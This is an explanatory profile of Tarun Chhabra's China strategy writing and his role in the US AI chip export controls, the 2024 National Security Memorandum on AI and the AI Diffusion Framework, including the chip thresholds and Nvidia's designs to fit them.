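# Tarun Chhabra on AI, chip export controls and national security policy

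## Chhabra's career and his early writing on China

Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy from 2021 to January 2025 at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy across departments, and rose to be its coordinator for technology and national security. During that time, the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, beginning with rules issued in October 2022. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and argues for limiting China's supply of AI chips. His inside knowledge of the policy gives his account weight, but his employer competes with Chinese AI developers, which is a reason to check that account against other evidence.

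Chhabra grew up in Shreveport, Louisiana, and earned degrees from Stanford, Oxford and Harvard Law School, according to *Tarun Chhabra*, a profile by ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute. He also studied in Moscow on a Fulbright fellowship and worked in the office of the United Nations Secretary-General. He wrote speeches for two US secretaries of defence from 2013 to 2015; the dates come from a profile by the Institute for China-America Studies, also titled *Tarun Chhabra*. He then served on President Obama's NSC staff as director for human rights and national security issues (2015–16) and director for strategic planning (2016–17).

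He spent most of the Trump years at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that opened in January 2019. He wrote his main work on China in this period. He returned to the NSC in 2021 as senior director for technology and national security. According to his Aspen Security Forum speaker biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, he "led the development" of US policy on export controls, investment controls and data security, and also led the diplomacy with allies on them. The biography is thin support for such a large claim because it doesn't link him to any particular rule or decision.

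After leaving government, Chhabra joined Anthropic and became a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The latest dated record of both posts is *Tarun Chhabra*, a February 2026 biography on file with the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. He probably still holds both posts in December 2026.

### Chips, licences and the offices that handle them

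Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and running one means doing arithmetic with those numbers to answer each question. Logic chips do this work, and CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* identifies the most advanced of them as the ones that matter for AI. People in the field call this processing power "compute". Research ideas and software cross borders easily, but chips are physical goods from a small number of factories, so a government can block their sale.

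American firms such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips but pay other companies to make them. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reported that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made 92% of the most advanced chips that US firms design. Dutch and Japanese companies build the photolithography machines that chip factories use to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and Japanese and American companies supply much of the other specialised equipment. Chinese factories make older chips in large numbers, but Defense One (2024) reported that China still could not mass-produce the most advanced ones on its own as of October 2024.

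Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods (such as chips), software or know-how abroad, or that require a licence, which the government can refuse. The rules can depend on who the buyer is (an "end-user" control) or how the buyer plans to use the product (an "end-use" control). A ban can badly damage a firm that has no other supplier. When the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, commentators widely called it a death sentence, because ZTE relied on Qualcomm's chips and Google's Android software. The department later withdrew the ban.

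The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls on chips. NSC staff bring the departments together, work out what the president wants and press for agreement, but they do not write export rules. BIS would therefore issue any chip rule that Chhabra shaped, and his contribution is hard to see from outside.

### Democracy as the centre of strategy

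Chhabra's fullest early statement on China is a Brookings paper of February 2019, *The China challenge, democracy, and U.S. grand strategy*. He granted that the Soviet Union had been the greater military threat but argued that China may prove more dangerous to democracy and liberal values.

He began with how Beijing behaves abroad. It invests, cultivates elites and punishes critics instead of asking other countries to adopt its doctrine, as Moscow did, and so it meets less resistance. He doubted that Soviet political interference could have moved as far and as fast in Australia as China's had, and attributed the difference to a general belief that China has no great ideological ambitions.

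Chhabra discussed AI in his argument about China as a tool of surveillance. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to combine data from the country's technology giants with the state's own monitoring to predict and then steer people's behavior, a tool earlier dictators didn't have. He also pointed to exports, citing a finding by Freedom House, a group that rates political freedom, that Chinese companies were building systems in almost 20 countries to spot threats to "public order".

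The rest of Chhabra's case was economic. In 1953, President Eisenhower's planners could assume that Soviet power would decline and that time therefore favoured the free world. Chhabra thought it unsafe to make the same assumption about China, which forty years ago was poorer per head than Bangladesh or Chad and had since become the world's second-largest economy. Trade also gave Beijing ways to put pressure on other countries that Moscow never had. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, China broke off trade talks with Norway and put sanctions on its salmon, and diplomatic relations did not resume until 2016.

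Much of this is advice about what to plan for, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. Chhabra listed China's demographic and productivity problems but wrote that American planners must assume its model will stay dynamic. A reader who expects those problems to weaken China soon can accept most of his facts and still think the comparison with the Soviet Union is exaggerated.

Chhabra's policy proposals drew on the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's distinction between "milieu goals", which improve a state's surroundings, and "possession goals", which protect something the state already holds. American governments had treated democracy abroad as a milieu goal, but Chhabra wanted them to treat it as a possession goal and give priority to allies in Europe and Asia whose democracies Washington had long taken for granted. He called for heavy public investment at home, economic alternatives to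 China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, partial economic separation from China, and new institutions to keep AI compatible with liberal values. He used the ZTE case to show how entangled the two economies were, but did not propose controls on chips.

### The objection from his colleagues

Two fellow China specialists disputed the ideological part of Chhabra's argument in a Brookings discussion with him, published as *Rethinking US-China Competition* (2019). Mira Rapp-Hooper, then at Yale, argued that Beijing does not necessarily want to export the content of its ideology, which is bound up with Chinese tradition, and that it appeals to other governments partly by promising to leave their internal affairs alone. She saw selling surveillance equipment as fundamentally different from what the Soviet Union did through an international communist party. Ryan Hass, who had handled China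 on Obama's NSC staff, doubted that anybody wants the Chinese model, and noted that even the ethnic Chinese societies of Taiwan and Singapore are not drawn to it. He thought the party uses ideology defensively, to stay in power.

If they are right, a strategy built around democracy is based on a misreading of China's aims. Partners may also find it too demanding. Rapp-Hooper cited Japan, which has tied its security to the United States but still wants economic cooperation with China, as a sign that countries in the region will not simply choose sides.

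Chhabra had already addressed this in the February paper, where he wrote that it "may be beside the point" whether China's support for autocracy is defensive, because policymakers should worry about its cumulative effect. In the discussion he added that the spread of democracy or dictatorship tends to follow the regimes of the leading powers, so a stronger authoritarian China is bad for democracy whatever its leaders intend. He repeated the point that October in an interview, the Center on National Security's *The Challenge of China* (2019), saying that loans without conditions on transparency, together with surveillance technology for governments that want it, shift the balance towards authoritarian rule.

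This deals with Rapp-Hooper's point about intentions better than with Hass's about appeal. Rush Doshi, a China scholar who took part in the discussion, took a middle position, arguing that many governments have little interest in China's system but a good deal of interest in its surveillance tools. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a contributor to Chhabra's own Brookings project, later found relatively little correlation between a country's adoption of Chinese surveillance platforms and its level of democracy or freedom. Her finding fits Chhabra's warning that such systems would reach democracies as well as autocracies, but it does not show that they make countries less free, as he feared.

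### Rivalry as a reason for reform at home

In February 2020 Chhabra made the argument to the American left in *The Left Should Play The China Card*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay whose authors also included the political scientist Dominic Tierney. Many progressives feared that talk of rivalry would increase xenophobia and military budgets. The essay, also published on the Brookings site, counters that competition with a foreign power has often helped progressives get what they wanted.

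The supporting evidence is historical. Federal spending rose from $6.8 billion in 1938 to $98.3 billion in 1945, the top income tax rate reached 94%, and the 1940s and 1950s were unusually equal decades. The Cold War brought federal money for highways, schools and science. It also helped end school segregation, since the government told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination helped communist propaganda. Reform stalled when rivalry faded in the 1920s and again in the 1990s.

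The authors therefore proposed doubling or tripling federal research spending (about $66 billion in 2017), reversing cuts to universities, and easing the path to citizenship for foreign students and entrepreneurs in critical fields. They asked progressives to distinguish China's government from the Chinese people and to keep working with Beijing on climate and disease.

The Nation's *Why Confrontation With China Threatens the Progressive Agenda*, an essay written during Trump's first term and not in reply to Chhabra, draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It argues that rivalry may well raise public spending, but that most of the money goes to the military. The wartime budget figures are poor evidence against that, since the growth was overwhelmingly for fighting a war. The examples of schools, science and civil rights are better evidence, although they show only that rivalry helped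 reforms that already had strong movements behind them.

### Decoupling and the first proposals on chips

Chhabra's views on trade with China were more selective than his language about the threat suggests. In the 2019 discussion, he called some economic decoupling inevitable because the two countries' interdependence had grown far beyond their trust in each other. He also criticized the Trump administration for confusing a real security problem, the telecommunications firm Huawei, with its trade war. He told the Center on National Security that decoupling should proceed sector by sector. He considered telecommunications an obvious candidate, but not necessarily Android or Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow, because America gains when others build on its platforms. He also wanted talks with Beijing on AI safety and security.

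In the same interview, Chhabra said there might be very good reasons to protect chipmaking equipment, but that if the United States acted without its allies, manufacturing skill and jobs could move to allied countries, which would then sell to China anyway. He expected hard conversations with allies about export controls, like those of the Cold War.

Four months later, Chhabra was the fourth of five authors on *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a CSET report with specific proposals for how democracies could shape AI together. They argued that no single country can match the combined talent, data and computing power of the United States and its allies, and that authoritarian governments were already exporting their own uses of AI. They scored allied countries on 84 measures and surveyed officials, though only 15 people from 11 countries and the European Union replied.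 Their ten initiatives, grouped under the headings "defend", "network" and "project", include sharing harmless datasets, funding privacy-preserving machine learning and setting up common screening of Chinese investments.

The third initiative was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". China was importing more than $260 billion of semiconductors a year, one and a half times what it spent on oil, and could not make leading-edge chips itself. The authors estimated that Taiwan alone had 69% of the world's logic chip capacity, giving more weight to the most advanced production. They proposed that Washington coordinate controls on photolithography machines with the Netherlands and Japan, and on other chipmaking tools with Japan. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would then agree on the terms for selling advanced AI chips to China.

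The purpose was to keep China dependent on imported chips rather than cut it off. This is hard to reconcile with what Chhabra said in 2019, when he called deep interdependence between rivals destabilising and wanted both sides to reduce it. In his Brookings paper, he had accused Beijing of reducing its own dependence on the United States while preserving other countries' dependence on China. *Agile Alliances* recommended much the same approach towards China. He would probably reply, as he said in the June discussion, that China was already decoupling in high technology under its Made in China 2025 plan, so the United States could only choose how to respond.

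Chhabra, Doshi, Hass and Emilie Kimball led "Global China", a Brookings programme that began in May 2019, in which specialists examined what China was doing in their region or field. The April 2020 instalment on technology included the fullest version of the chip argument, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* by Khan and Flynn (2020). They wrote that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories but could succeed only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it chipmaking machines. Without the machines, China would find advanced production nearly impossible for the foreseeable future, and factories would be built in democracies instead. Those democracies could then sell China finished chips while refusing particular users and uses, such as weapons and repressive surveillance.

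In their overview of the instalment in *Global China*, Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues (2020) summarised both this case and the views of contributors who wanted the United States to outcompete China rather than contain it, without taking a position on either. They praised the whole set of contributions as an agenda worth policymakers' attention. The evidence that Chhabra personally favoured controls on chipmaking equipment before he returned to government therefore comes mostly from one initiative in a report with five authors. He was back at the White House by the time Brookings (2021) presented the book that grew out of the project.

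## The chip export controls of 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued rules that all but ended sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and cut Chinese factories off from much of the equipment they needed to make their own. The work had begun during the presidential transition, when Biden's team told its technology advisers to start on controls for chipmaking equipment, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The advisers then extended the plan to AI chips themselves. That went further than the 2020 report Chhabra co-wrote, which proposed that democracies agree on terms for selling such chips to China.

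### From strategy paper to rule

Several of the planners came from CSET. Its director, Jason Matheny, became Biden's deputy assistant for technology and national security, and Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate. Chris McGuire, who had led research for a congressional commission on AI, also joined the directorate. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a study of the administration's China strategy, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). They report that McGuire, working with Chhabra and the NSC's economics staff, led the search for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and legal ways to use them. By summer 2021 the directorate had set out its approach in an internal paper, which the NSC's Principals Committee approved.

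The team assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with compute, and that a small early restriction would therefore have a large effect later. A first plan was ready by late 2021, but the rules took almost another year because the departments disagreed about how far to go. Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China much. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward their view. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted tighter limits. Biden sided with them, though he told his staff to "use a scalpel".

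Treasury's case resembled the argument in Chhabra's 2020 report for keeping China dependent on imported chips. He has since turned against that argument. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he challenged anyone to name a sector in which keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked.

Two developments in 2022 sped up the decision. Nvidia was about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then, in August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, a reaction that one official said "enabled us to pull the trigger". On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The administration published the rules six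 weeks later.

Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. One of them, from Commerce, which was wary of the policy, said he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". These accounts are better evidence than a speaker biography because they come from people who watched him work. But the officials are unnamed, and neither they nor Chivvis and Hsia connect him with any particular threshold or clause.

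### "As large of a lead as possible"

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a new aim three weeks before the rules, in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones, such as advanced logic and memory chips.

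Chivvis and Hsia explain the technical reason for the change. Enough older chips, run together, can match the compute of fewer new ones if their owner pays for the extra hardware and electricity. A two-generation lead in chips therefore doesn't guarantee a lead in training AI models, and officials assumed that China would pay the extra cost.

On September 30, Chhabra told a Brookings audience that the government needed to "extend absolute advantage". He also said that a control makes no sense if China can reproduce the technology overnight, or if another country's firms will take over the sales. He considered chipmaking equipment some of the most exquisite machinery in existence, so China clearly could not reproduce it overnight. But controlling it would make sense only if the allies that also made such equipment joined in.

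Chhabra, a former speechwriter, defended Sullivan's line in the ChinaTalk interview without claiming to have written it. He said the Western governments that coordinated their Cold War export controls through a committee called CoCom had never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. By his account, that goal became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable enemy. His argument depends on his judgement that China is planning for a war with the United States. Someone who sees China mainly as an economic competitor has less reason to abandon the two-generation goal.

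### What the October 2022 rules restricted

BIS required a licence for a chip only if it reached limits on both computing power and interconnect speed. The computing power limit was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a chip that communicates slowly is less useful for training, however fast it calculates.

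Sellers could still apply for a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications. The bureau also used the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Without this rule, a Taiwanese factory could have gone on supplying advanced chips to China. The Trump administration had used the rule in 2020, after its first restrictions on Huawei failed because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports.

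Controls on chipmaking equipment depended on what the buyer's factory could produce. In a public briefing on the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) said it had restricted American tools and components for any Chinese factory able to make logic or memory chips above set thresholds. For logic chips, the threshold was the 16 or 14 nanometre generation, roughly when manufacturers switched from flat transistors to ones raised from the silicon. Factories making older chips could keep buying most tools. BIS also treated Chinese plants owned by American or allied companies more leniently, judging their applications case by case.

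The last part of the rules restricted the help that Americans could give. Machines this complicated need engineers to install and maintain them, and a Chinese factory might get that help from Americans even if none of its machines were American. Earlier law generally restricted such help only when the person knew that it served a forbidden purpose, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that this was hard to know because China had deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military industry. From October 12, "US persons", which covers companies, citizens and permanent residents, needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China even if they couldn't tell what the chips were for.

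### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

According to Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 only just met both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which multiplied by eight gives a score of 4,992, just over the limit, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For the Chinese market, Nvidia produced the A800, which had the same computing power but an interconnect that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. It needed no licence because it fell below one of the two limits. Nvidia slowed the H100's interconnect in the same way to make the H800.

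Officials spent months in 2023 arguing about where to set the new limits on chip exports. Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the other three agencies and the White House refused. The account names no one at the White House, so Chhabra's part in that decision is unclear.

BIS issued the revised chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on October 17, 2023. It dropped the interconnect test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS also began to measure "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that this was to stop companies from buying a larger number of small chips and combining them. A chip scoring at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density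 reached 5.92. A lower tier covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 limit for lower-scoring chips. The density is low because Nvidia started with a large, advanced chip and disabled much of its computing capacity.

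| Chip | Score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The H20 has less than half the A100's computing power, but its interconnect is faster and it moves data in and out of memory about twice as quickly as the best version of the A100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, so the 2023 limits were much stricter about training than about use. Biden officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned the H20, but they left office without doing so, and its sale became a dispute for the next administration.

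### Memory, equipment and investment

In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies that design their own AI processors need this memory as much as Nvidia does. The restriction covered memory sold separately but not memory packaged with a processor, so it did not stop sales of the H20. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. The AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, followed in January 2025.

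Export controls cover goods and know-how, but an American investor can also help a Chinese company with advice, contacts and credibility. At Brookings in 2022, Chhabra called this "technology acceleration" and said existing rules did not address it. He wanted the government to collect information on such investments and set clear red lines, since a lengthy review could amount to a ban on fast-moving deals. On August 9, 2023, Biden ordered the Treasury to prohibit certain American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and the Treasury issued its final rule in October 2024. A former Treasury official gave Chivvis and Hsia a reason much like Chhabra's, saying that China had plenty of capital and the aim was to deny it the expertise that comes with foreign money.

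### Weapons as the official reason

The government justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2022 that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to run autonomous systems. It also cited China's surveillance of its citizens. Throughout, the bureau treated AI mostly as a way to improve weapons, planning or surveillance.

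Chhabra later described the priorities differently, telling ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. But he said people could most easily understand that computers built with these chips model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He said the chips did have these uses, but not at the scale that export controls would really affect. Designing weapons takes a small share of the chips a country might import, whereas companies training and running AI models want enormous numbers.

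Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military purpose of the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real aim was economic competition. He argues that the Chinese army will get the computing it needs whether or not Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips.

Chhabra's remark supports part of this, since he concedes that officials led with an example that explained little of what the rules would do. It doesn't show that the security motive was false. He had named large language models alongside weapons development at Brookings in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT made such models famous, so he didn't add the concern about AI afterwards. He argues that Chinese companies can't refuse to help the army and security services, so any powerful commercial AI will reach them. He accepts that acting on this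 means harming some ordinary commerce, and thinks the harm is easier to justify as AI becomes more powerful. This doesn't answer Ball's objection that if the army needs relatively few chips, a control on the whole economy has to be justified by what AI might become.

### Persuading the Netherlands and Japan

Chhabra had warned in 2019 that controls on equipment could fail if Washington acted alone. Washington needed the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron. By October 2022, negotiations with both governments had moved slowly for months, and the White House went ahead without them. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, called this "a down payment" to show the allies that America had "skin in the game".

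The talks then sped up. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow the American lead. They still disagreed with Washington about which companies and tools to restrict and whether their own nationals could service machines in China. The American rules were stricter on each point. Raimondo led much of the later pressure, and a person familiar with the negotiations told The Wire China that she was willing to threaten allies to get more from them.

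Chhabra worked on this diplomacy himself. At Brookings he mentioned a call at 6:30 that morning with "a key ally" about the economic effects of the restrictions. He preferred to negotiate with the few countries that dominate a given industry, because the talks concerned some of their most profitable companies and were hard to keep confidential in a large group.

In 2025 he drew two lessons. One was that the White House has to deal directly with the offices of foreign leaders, because only they can reconcile a country's commercial, defence and diplomatic interests in a single decision. The other was that moving first matters, because a presidential decision shows allies that the United States is serious. The speed of the January agreement fits the second lesson. However, Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan's government could accept losing business in China but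 "cannot accept conflict with the United States". He also said Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI, so fear of Washington wasn't its only motive. Allies who join partly under pressure may do no more than they must, and Dutch and Japanese controls did remain looser than the American ones.

### Too slow, and with too many gaps

Some of the harshest criticism came from politicians who wanted the controls to work. On the first anniversary of the rules, the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher praised them as a signature achievement but accused BIS of refusing to enforce them while China found ways around them (*Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls*, 2023). Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a review that BIS too often put companies' commercial interests ahead of national security.

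The 2022 rules left gaps. They allowed the A800 and H800 and did not cover the foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China, which BIS brought under control a year later. Evidence of smuggling grew, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was none. In October 2024, news broke that TSMC may have inadvertently made chips for Huawei. One person familiar with the equipment makers' lobbying said the companies had persuaded many officials to accept narrowly targeted rules, which let them continue "a ton of business in China".

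Delay also gave buyers time to stock up. When companies complained in 2023 that they had received too little warning of the original rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The same reasoning applies to the government's own delays. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 until the 2023 revision, and their factories could keep ordering Dutch and Japanese machines while those governments worked out their restrictions. Some of this delay was deliberate, because officials had chosen to tighten the controls gradually, with annual updates as chips improved, which gave Nvidia fixed limits to design for between revisions.

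Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS, said that officials did their best with information that kept changing. Companies' complaint was the opposite of Congress's. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rules, so cautious firms would give up lawful sales. In December 2024, Raimondo, whose department enforced the policy, said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

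In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), his written statement to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra agreed with those who had wanted the Biden administration to do more. He wrote that its action had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to preserve and lengthen the American lead in AI. He still defended the October 2022 controls, which he said had "meaningfully constrained" China's AI development, and asked where the competition would stand without them.

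The statement is a notable concession from someone who held the NSC's technology post for the whole period, though not quite an admission of personal error. He was writing for Anthropic, in the first person plural, and did not say which decisions had come too late or who had delayed them. He had been more direct three months earlier, when ChinaTalk asked him about the pace of the controls. He said that the person leading technology policy would "of course" say they could have done more, faster, and described the delays as part of balancing industry's interests against national security. The accounts of the 2021 and 2022 debates mostly support him, since they describe his directorate as among those pushing for stronger controls and the main resistance as coming from the Treasury, Commerce and industry. They contain much less about whether he also misjudged anything, such as the interconnect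 limit that Nvidia got around within months.

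## AI policy in Biden's last year

In 2024 the Biden administration expanded its AI policy beyond restricting which chips China could buy. It set rules for how American agencies should use AI, and then for how many advanced chips most of the world could import. Chhabra held the NSC's technology post throughout. There is good evidence of his part in the talks with China and a partnership with India, but little evidence of his part in the year's two largest policies, the National Security Memorandum on AI and the AI Diffusion Framework.

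### Talks with China in Geneva

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in November 2023 that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Chhabra and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, according to the White House readout, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, names both men as co-chairs, alongside the Chinese diplomat Yang Tao.

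Chhabra had called for talks with Beijing on AI safety in 2019, but the talks that were eventually held achieved little. The two sides described their approaches to managing AI risk, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, reported that China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The export controls had given China an obvious grievance to raise. The two sides reached no agreement, though the stated American aim was only to keep lines of communication open while the countries competed.

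The United States had more success at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024.

### What the National Security Memorandum ordered

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024), which set out how federal agencies should use and protect AI. His three aims were to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to shape international rules. Such a memorandum binds the government but not private companies, which were building nearly all of the most capable models.

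Much of the text therefore concerned how agencies could get those models. Biden gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group was to make contracting easier for companies without experienced government sales teams. Biden also made attracting foreign AI specialists a national security priority. Chhabra had co-written a similar proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, though many others in Washington held the same view.

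The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the main point of contact for testing frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Within 180 days it was to test at least two of them before release, if their developers agreed. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyber risks. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks, which involve restricted weapons data, and finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

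Biden also wanted to protect what he called "critical technical artifacts", information that would make a model much cheaper to copy or use. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. He told intelligence agencies to find the points where a foreign government could disrupt the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would reveal training methods. The White House chief of staff's office would coordinate faster permits for data centres, clean power plants and transmission lines, though Biden set no target for how much power to add.

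### Forbidden uses and nuclear weapons

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day, barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also barred them from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

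Other uses were allowed with conditions. The military could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and kept trained staff responsible for the estimate. "High-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, required a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for up to a year at a time. Autonomous weapons fell under a separate Pentagon directive, so the framework did little to restrict them.

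Three weeks later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as recorded by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. This was the clearest common position the two governments reached on military AI under Biden. It was a political statement with no means of verification, and it covered only the final decision, which AI could still influence through the warnings and analysis that reach a leader. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, found that no dedicated international framework governed AI in nuclear systems. The available accounts don't mention Chhabra in connection with the statement, and the American readout of the Geneva talks doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

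### Chhabra's part, and what Trump kept

The evidence that Chhabra worked on the memorandum is indirect. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the NSC prepared it. Sullivan thanked his NSC colleagues as a group when he launched it (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). Chhabra ran technology policy at the NSC, so he very probably worked on the memorandum. But the White House also had a special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, and nothing public shows which provisions each of them shaped.

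Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so even the tasks with a 90-day deadline fell to his successor. The American Institute of Physics noted at the time that this left much of the memorandum to the next administration's discretion. Trump replaced it in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's version outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

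The two memoranda have much in common. Trump also ordered faster purchasing, more secure computing facilities and new testing methods. He offered AI companies help against theft, including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He added a requirement that no supplier be able to disable or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval.

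The largest difference is in the safeguards. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum along with its "associated guidance", and his own memorandum has no comparable list of forbidden uses. It bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance in general terms, and gives officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and a classified annex. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies received little guidance on how to protect civil liberties in practice. A general duty to obey the law is harder to check than a specific ban, so there is good reason to regret the loss of the old list, even though agencies could waive many of Biden's other precautions.

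### How the AI Diffusion Framework worked

Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries, or buy them there through shell companies. In 2023 the administration had responded by requiring licences to export chips to several more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that officials thought this case-by-case method was too slow to use worldwide.

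The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
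| Two | Most of the world, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and trusted operators |
| Three | China, Russia and other adversaries | Effectively blocked |

The cap for a second-tier country was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, and a government could double it by reaching an agreement with Washington. BIS set the cap in computing power, using the score from the earlier chip rules, so newer chips used it up faster. An H100 scores about 15,800 and Nvidia's later B200 about 36,000, so the cap allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

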